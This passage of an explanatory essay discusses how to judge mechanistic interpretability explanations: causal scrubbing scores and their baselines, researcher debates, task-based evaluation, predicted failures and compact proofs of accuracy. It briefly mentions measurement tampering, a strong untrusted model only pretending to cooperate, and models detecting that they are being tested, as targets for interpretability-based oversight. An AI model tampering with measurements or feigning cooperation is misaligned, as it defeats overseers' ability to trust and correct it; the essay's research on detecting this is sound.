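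Inferring that a part performs a task because the task depends on it is no safer in a network than in a brain. Plaut's reading network and the Atari chip both show that damaging a part can selectively impair a task even when the part isn't dedicated to it. Neither result depends on anything unique to living tissue. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the experiments on the chip's transistors had clear results but tested too coarse a question.

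Slow recovery, imprecise damage and missing baselines are reasons to distrust some brain lesion studies, but they mostly don't apply to neural networks, so interpretability researchers can't use them as an excuse. Researchers do face a problem that neurologists don't, because the value they choose to replace a part's output can create a signal that the part would never have sent on that input.

The comparison is weakest for findings about location. People's brains have broadly similar layouts, so a lesion in one patient can suggest what the same region does in another. Two networks with the same design may not share a layout. In the small attention model that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, training concentrated most of a signal in one head, but each head was equally likely to receive it. If larger models behave similarly, a head's importance in one network is little evidence that the head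 with the same number matters in another, even if both use the same mechanism.

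## What does a partial score tell us, and what other evidence could decide?

Most explanations of real networks get a partial score on an ablation test. Redwood Research's main account of two induction heads, for example, recovered 86% of the loss. That percentage is a position on a scale between two reference losses, and researchers have to choose which loss counts as 0%. It therefore doesn't show that the team understood 86% of what the heads do.

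### What 86% measures

In the induction experiment, a score of 0% meant a loss of 0.213 and 100% meant a loss of 0.160, so 86% corresponds to a loss of about 0.167. If the team had set 0% at a loss of 1, the same loss would have scored 99%.

The choice matters even more for the parenthesis checker. When Redwood tested all three of its claims together, the scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22 and an accuracy of 82%. The table shows four ways to score this result.

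| Measure | Zero point | Scrubbed network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Shuffled outputs (4.30) | 1.22 | 72% |
| Loss | Always giving a 26% probability of balance (0.57) | 1.22 | −113% |
| Loss, with confidence reset to 82% | Always giving a 26% probability of balance (0.57) | 0.47 | 18% |
| Accuracy | Always answering "unbalanced" (74%) | 82% | 31% |

The third row corrects for the scrubbed network's overconfidence in its wrong answers. One of the researchers expected that refitting the network's confidence would make it much better than a constant guess. Even a crude correction, assigning 82% confidence to every answer, brings the loss below that of the constant guess.

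An average also gives little weight to rare inputs. Suppose a network uses one mechanism for ordinary requests and another for dangerous requests, which make up 1% of the total. Suppose also that for both kinds of request, the loss is 1 at the zero point and 0 for the intact network.

| Explanation | Recovered on ordinary requests | Recovered on dangerous requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers only the ordinary mechanism | 100% | 0% | 99% |
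| Covers both mechanisms roughly | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Someone who wants to know what the network does with dangerous requests should prefer the explanation that scores 86%, because the other explanation leaves out the second mechanism entirely and loses only one percentage point as a result. Reporting the score separately for each kind of input would reveal the omission, but only if researchers already know which kinds to separate.

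We also need to know what other explanations would score. *Interpretability As A Science*, an essay on statistical testing, compares this to the claim that apples contain "a lot" of vitamin C, which may be true compared with all foods but false compared with other fruits. It proposes scoring many alternative explanations with the same measure to build a reference distribution. A score of 86% is unimpressive if explanations that permit equally disruptive swaps typically recover 80%, but if they typically recover 10%, it is strong evidence that the explanation captures something about the network, though it may still be incomplete.

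### The dispute over low scores

A few months into using causal scrubbing, Shlegeris wrote in the discussion under Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He had first taken the low scores to mean that the explanations were seriously incomplete. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but he no longer knew what to make of lower scores. He found it plausible that the explanations were already good enough for AI safety work, but also that they were practically useless.

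In a later review, he still considered the measure the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin", but he had become more pessimistic about the explanations. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and he expected this to remain infeasible. He said the negative results led Redwood to abandon interpretability, a decision he was glad of. He thought few others had adopted causal scrubbing, partly because it is annoying to implement and makes people's explanations look bad.

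Another researcher agreed that the low scores had discouraged people but pointed out that causal scrubbing had worked on toy models. This researcher had written a version of it to check an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), and the explanation held up well. Two others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles set by Stephen Casper.

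Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, was enthusiastic about causal scrubbing but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a real circuit. The toy models show that a good explanation can pass the test, and Redwood's revisions to the induction account suggest that a low score can have an identifiable cause. Nanda's concern remains, though, because the standard induction account, which recovered only 35%, might still have identified a real part of the mechanism.

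Shlegeris and Nanda discussed the broader question with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Oliver Habryka in an online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). One sceptical position in it is that current work "fails to explain much of the performance of models" and is probably far from useful, although a young field can improve.

In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a goal short of a full explanation: finding a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the network. This would rule out many possible interactions, even before anyone knew how the remaining ones worked. He thought Greenblatt's figure of 99% was a reasonable everyday standard for such a finding, but some cases might need a figure much closer to 100%. One reason is that errors accumulate. If a computation has 100 steps and an explanation is right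 about each one 99% of the time, with independent errors, it is right about all of them only 37% of the time.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people who search for circuits are already doing what Wentworth proposed. He said they can't recover 99% of the loss, even for a single behaviour, while keeping the explanation small. Another reader doubted that most interpretability researchers needed to explain nearly all of a model's performance for their work to be useful.

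In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda said he had moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models and towards treating interpretability as one useful tool among many. The survey by Barez and colleagues distinguishes "pragmatic" interpretability research, which is built around practical tasks, from "ambitious" interpretability research, which aims at complete understanding.

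### Judging explanations by their use

Shlegeris proposed that researchers keep the causal scrubbing score as a target when searching for explanations, but judge the explanations they find by whether they help with something else. Developers similarly train a language model to predict web text, but judge it largely by whether it can write plausible text. This way, researchers would not be grading explanations on the same score they had used to select them.

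He suggested asking whether an explanation helps someone construct inputs that make the model fail, or tell apart two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. For other work on model internals, he suggested tasks such as detecting measurement tampering, where a model makes the measurements look good without achieving what they are meant to measure.

Some uses of an explanation wouldn't require anyone to understand it. Redwood had hoped, for example, to compare explanations of why a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted one take similar actions. A difference in structure might reveal that the strong model was only pretending to cooperate. Thomas Kwa therefore asked whether circuits without labels might be useful even if human-readable explanations couldn't be found. A commenter left this open, since the answer probably depends on the network's design and how small the circuit has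 to be.

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports a practical test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks that break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. Nanda's team used these features to detect harmful requests and compared them with a simple linear classifier trained directly on the activations. The linear classifier did better on kinds of prompts that were absent from its training data, and the team gave SAEs a lower priority as a result. Testing only how well the features reproduced the model's activations would not have shown that a simpler method was better for this purpose.

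A false explanation can still be useful, as in the three-part network with a dormant route, where one would pass a test of control. A true explanation may also be of no use to anyone. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda defends objective tasks by arguing that researchers very easily fool themselves without them. He adds that the tasks should be decent proxies for goals nobody can test yet, such as stopping future models from thinking that they are being tested. Barez and colleagues list whether a task is a good proxy as one of the field's open problems.

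### Unfamiliar inputs and predicted failures

A prediction about a new kind of input is harder to get right by accident than one about more inputs of the same kind. In the discussion of the 2023 dialogue, Lucius Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into 50 numbers for traits such as furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever those numbers describe. A rival explanation is that the later layers store a separate concept for each animal.

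Both explanations can account for drawings of giraffes and elephants. To tell them apart, someone could set the 50 numbers to the traits of a unicorn, which never appeared in training. The later layers should draw a unicorn if they work from traits, but there is no reason to expect one if they only store familiar animals. The pruned pronoun circuits failed the same kind of test. They scored well until the researcher gave them two names of the same gender.

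Predicting a failure is especially informative when failures are rare. The parenthesis checker misclassifies about 1 in 10,000 random strings. If someone used an explanation to write ten strings and the network got eight wrong, the result would be very unlikely to be luck. But the strings might just be difficult, so a fair comparison would include equally unusual strings written without the explanation. For the same reason, OpenAI's successful prediction about long nested lists was weak evidence until the team linked the errors to a particular channel.

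Correctly predicting a network's failures from an explanation tests that explanation only on the failures someone thought to look for. Researchers can use an explanation to predict ten failures correctly, and it may still omit the mechanism that causes an eleventh.

### Proving a bound from an explanation

A proof can cover every input in a stated range. Running a network on all possible inputs proves its accuracy, but takes a long time and requires no understanding of the network. A correct explanation of how the network works can make the proof shorter.

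Suppose that in a version of the toy network, A reads only the first number, B only the second and C only the third. The network outputs yes if their contributions add up to more than 2. A researcher runs each part on the ten digits and finds these ranges:

- A and B each contribute between 4 and 5 if their number exceeds 3, and between −1 and 0 if it doesn't.
- C contributes between −0.5 and 0.

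If either of the first two numbers exceeds 3, the total is at least 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the network outputs yes. If neither does, the total is at most 0, so the network outputs no. The researcher checked from the weights that each part reads only one number, so 30 runs of single parts were enough to prove 100% accuracy on all 1,000 inputs.

Mistakes in the explanation make the proof longer or the guarantee weaker, but they can't make the guarantee false. If A also read the second number, for example, the check of the weights would fail, and the researcher would have to run A on 100 pairs of digits. Errors also can't cancel out unnoticed, as they can in an average loss, because the proof has to allow for the worst case.

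This caution can make the guaranteed accuracy much lower than the actual accuracy. Suppose C's contribution can fall to −1.5. When only one of the first two numbers exceeds 3, the guaranteed total is 4 − 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is too low. The proof then covers only the inputs where both numbers exceed 3 or neither does, and guarantees 52% accuracy. But if each part reaches its worst value on only one digit, the network may be right 99.8% of the time.

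Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used 102 proof strategies to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise with no structure to describe. As with C, a proof has to allow for the worst effect each piece of noise could have, and these allowances accumulate from step to step.

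A proof of this kind gives a partial score a clear meaning. A bound of 52% means that the explanation guarantees at least that accuracy, and the length of the proof shows how much work the explanation saved. The proof still doesn't single out one mechanism, since two explanations might support equally good proofs. Because the proof is about how well the network performs, harmful components matter only in that they could lower the guarantee.

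Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, used proofs to compare explanations of networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Two earlier studies had explained such networks differently, and neither explanation alone yielded a useful bound on accuracy. The paper's new explanation yielded proofs of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained, in about a third of the time needed to check every input.
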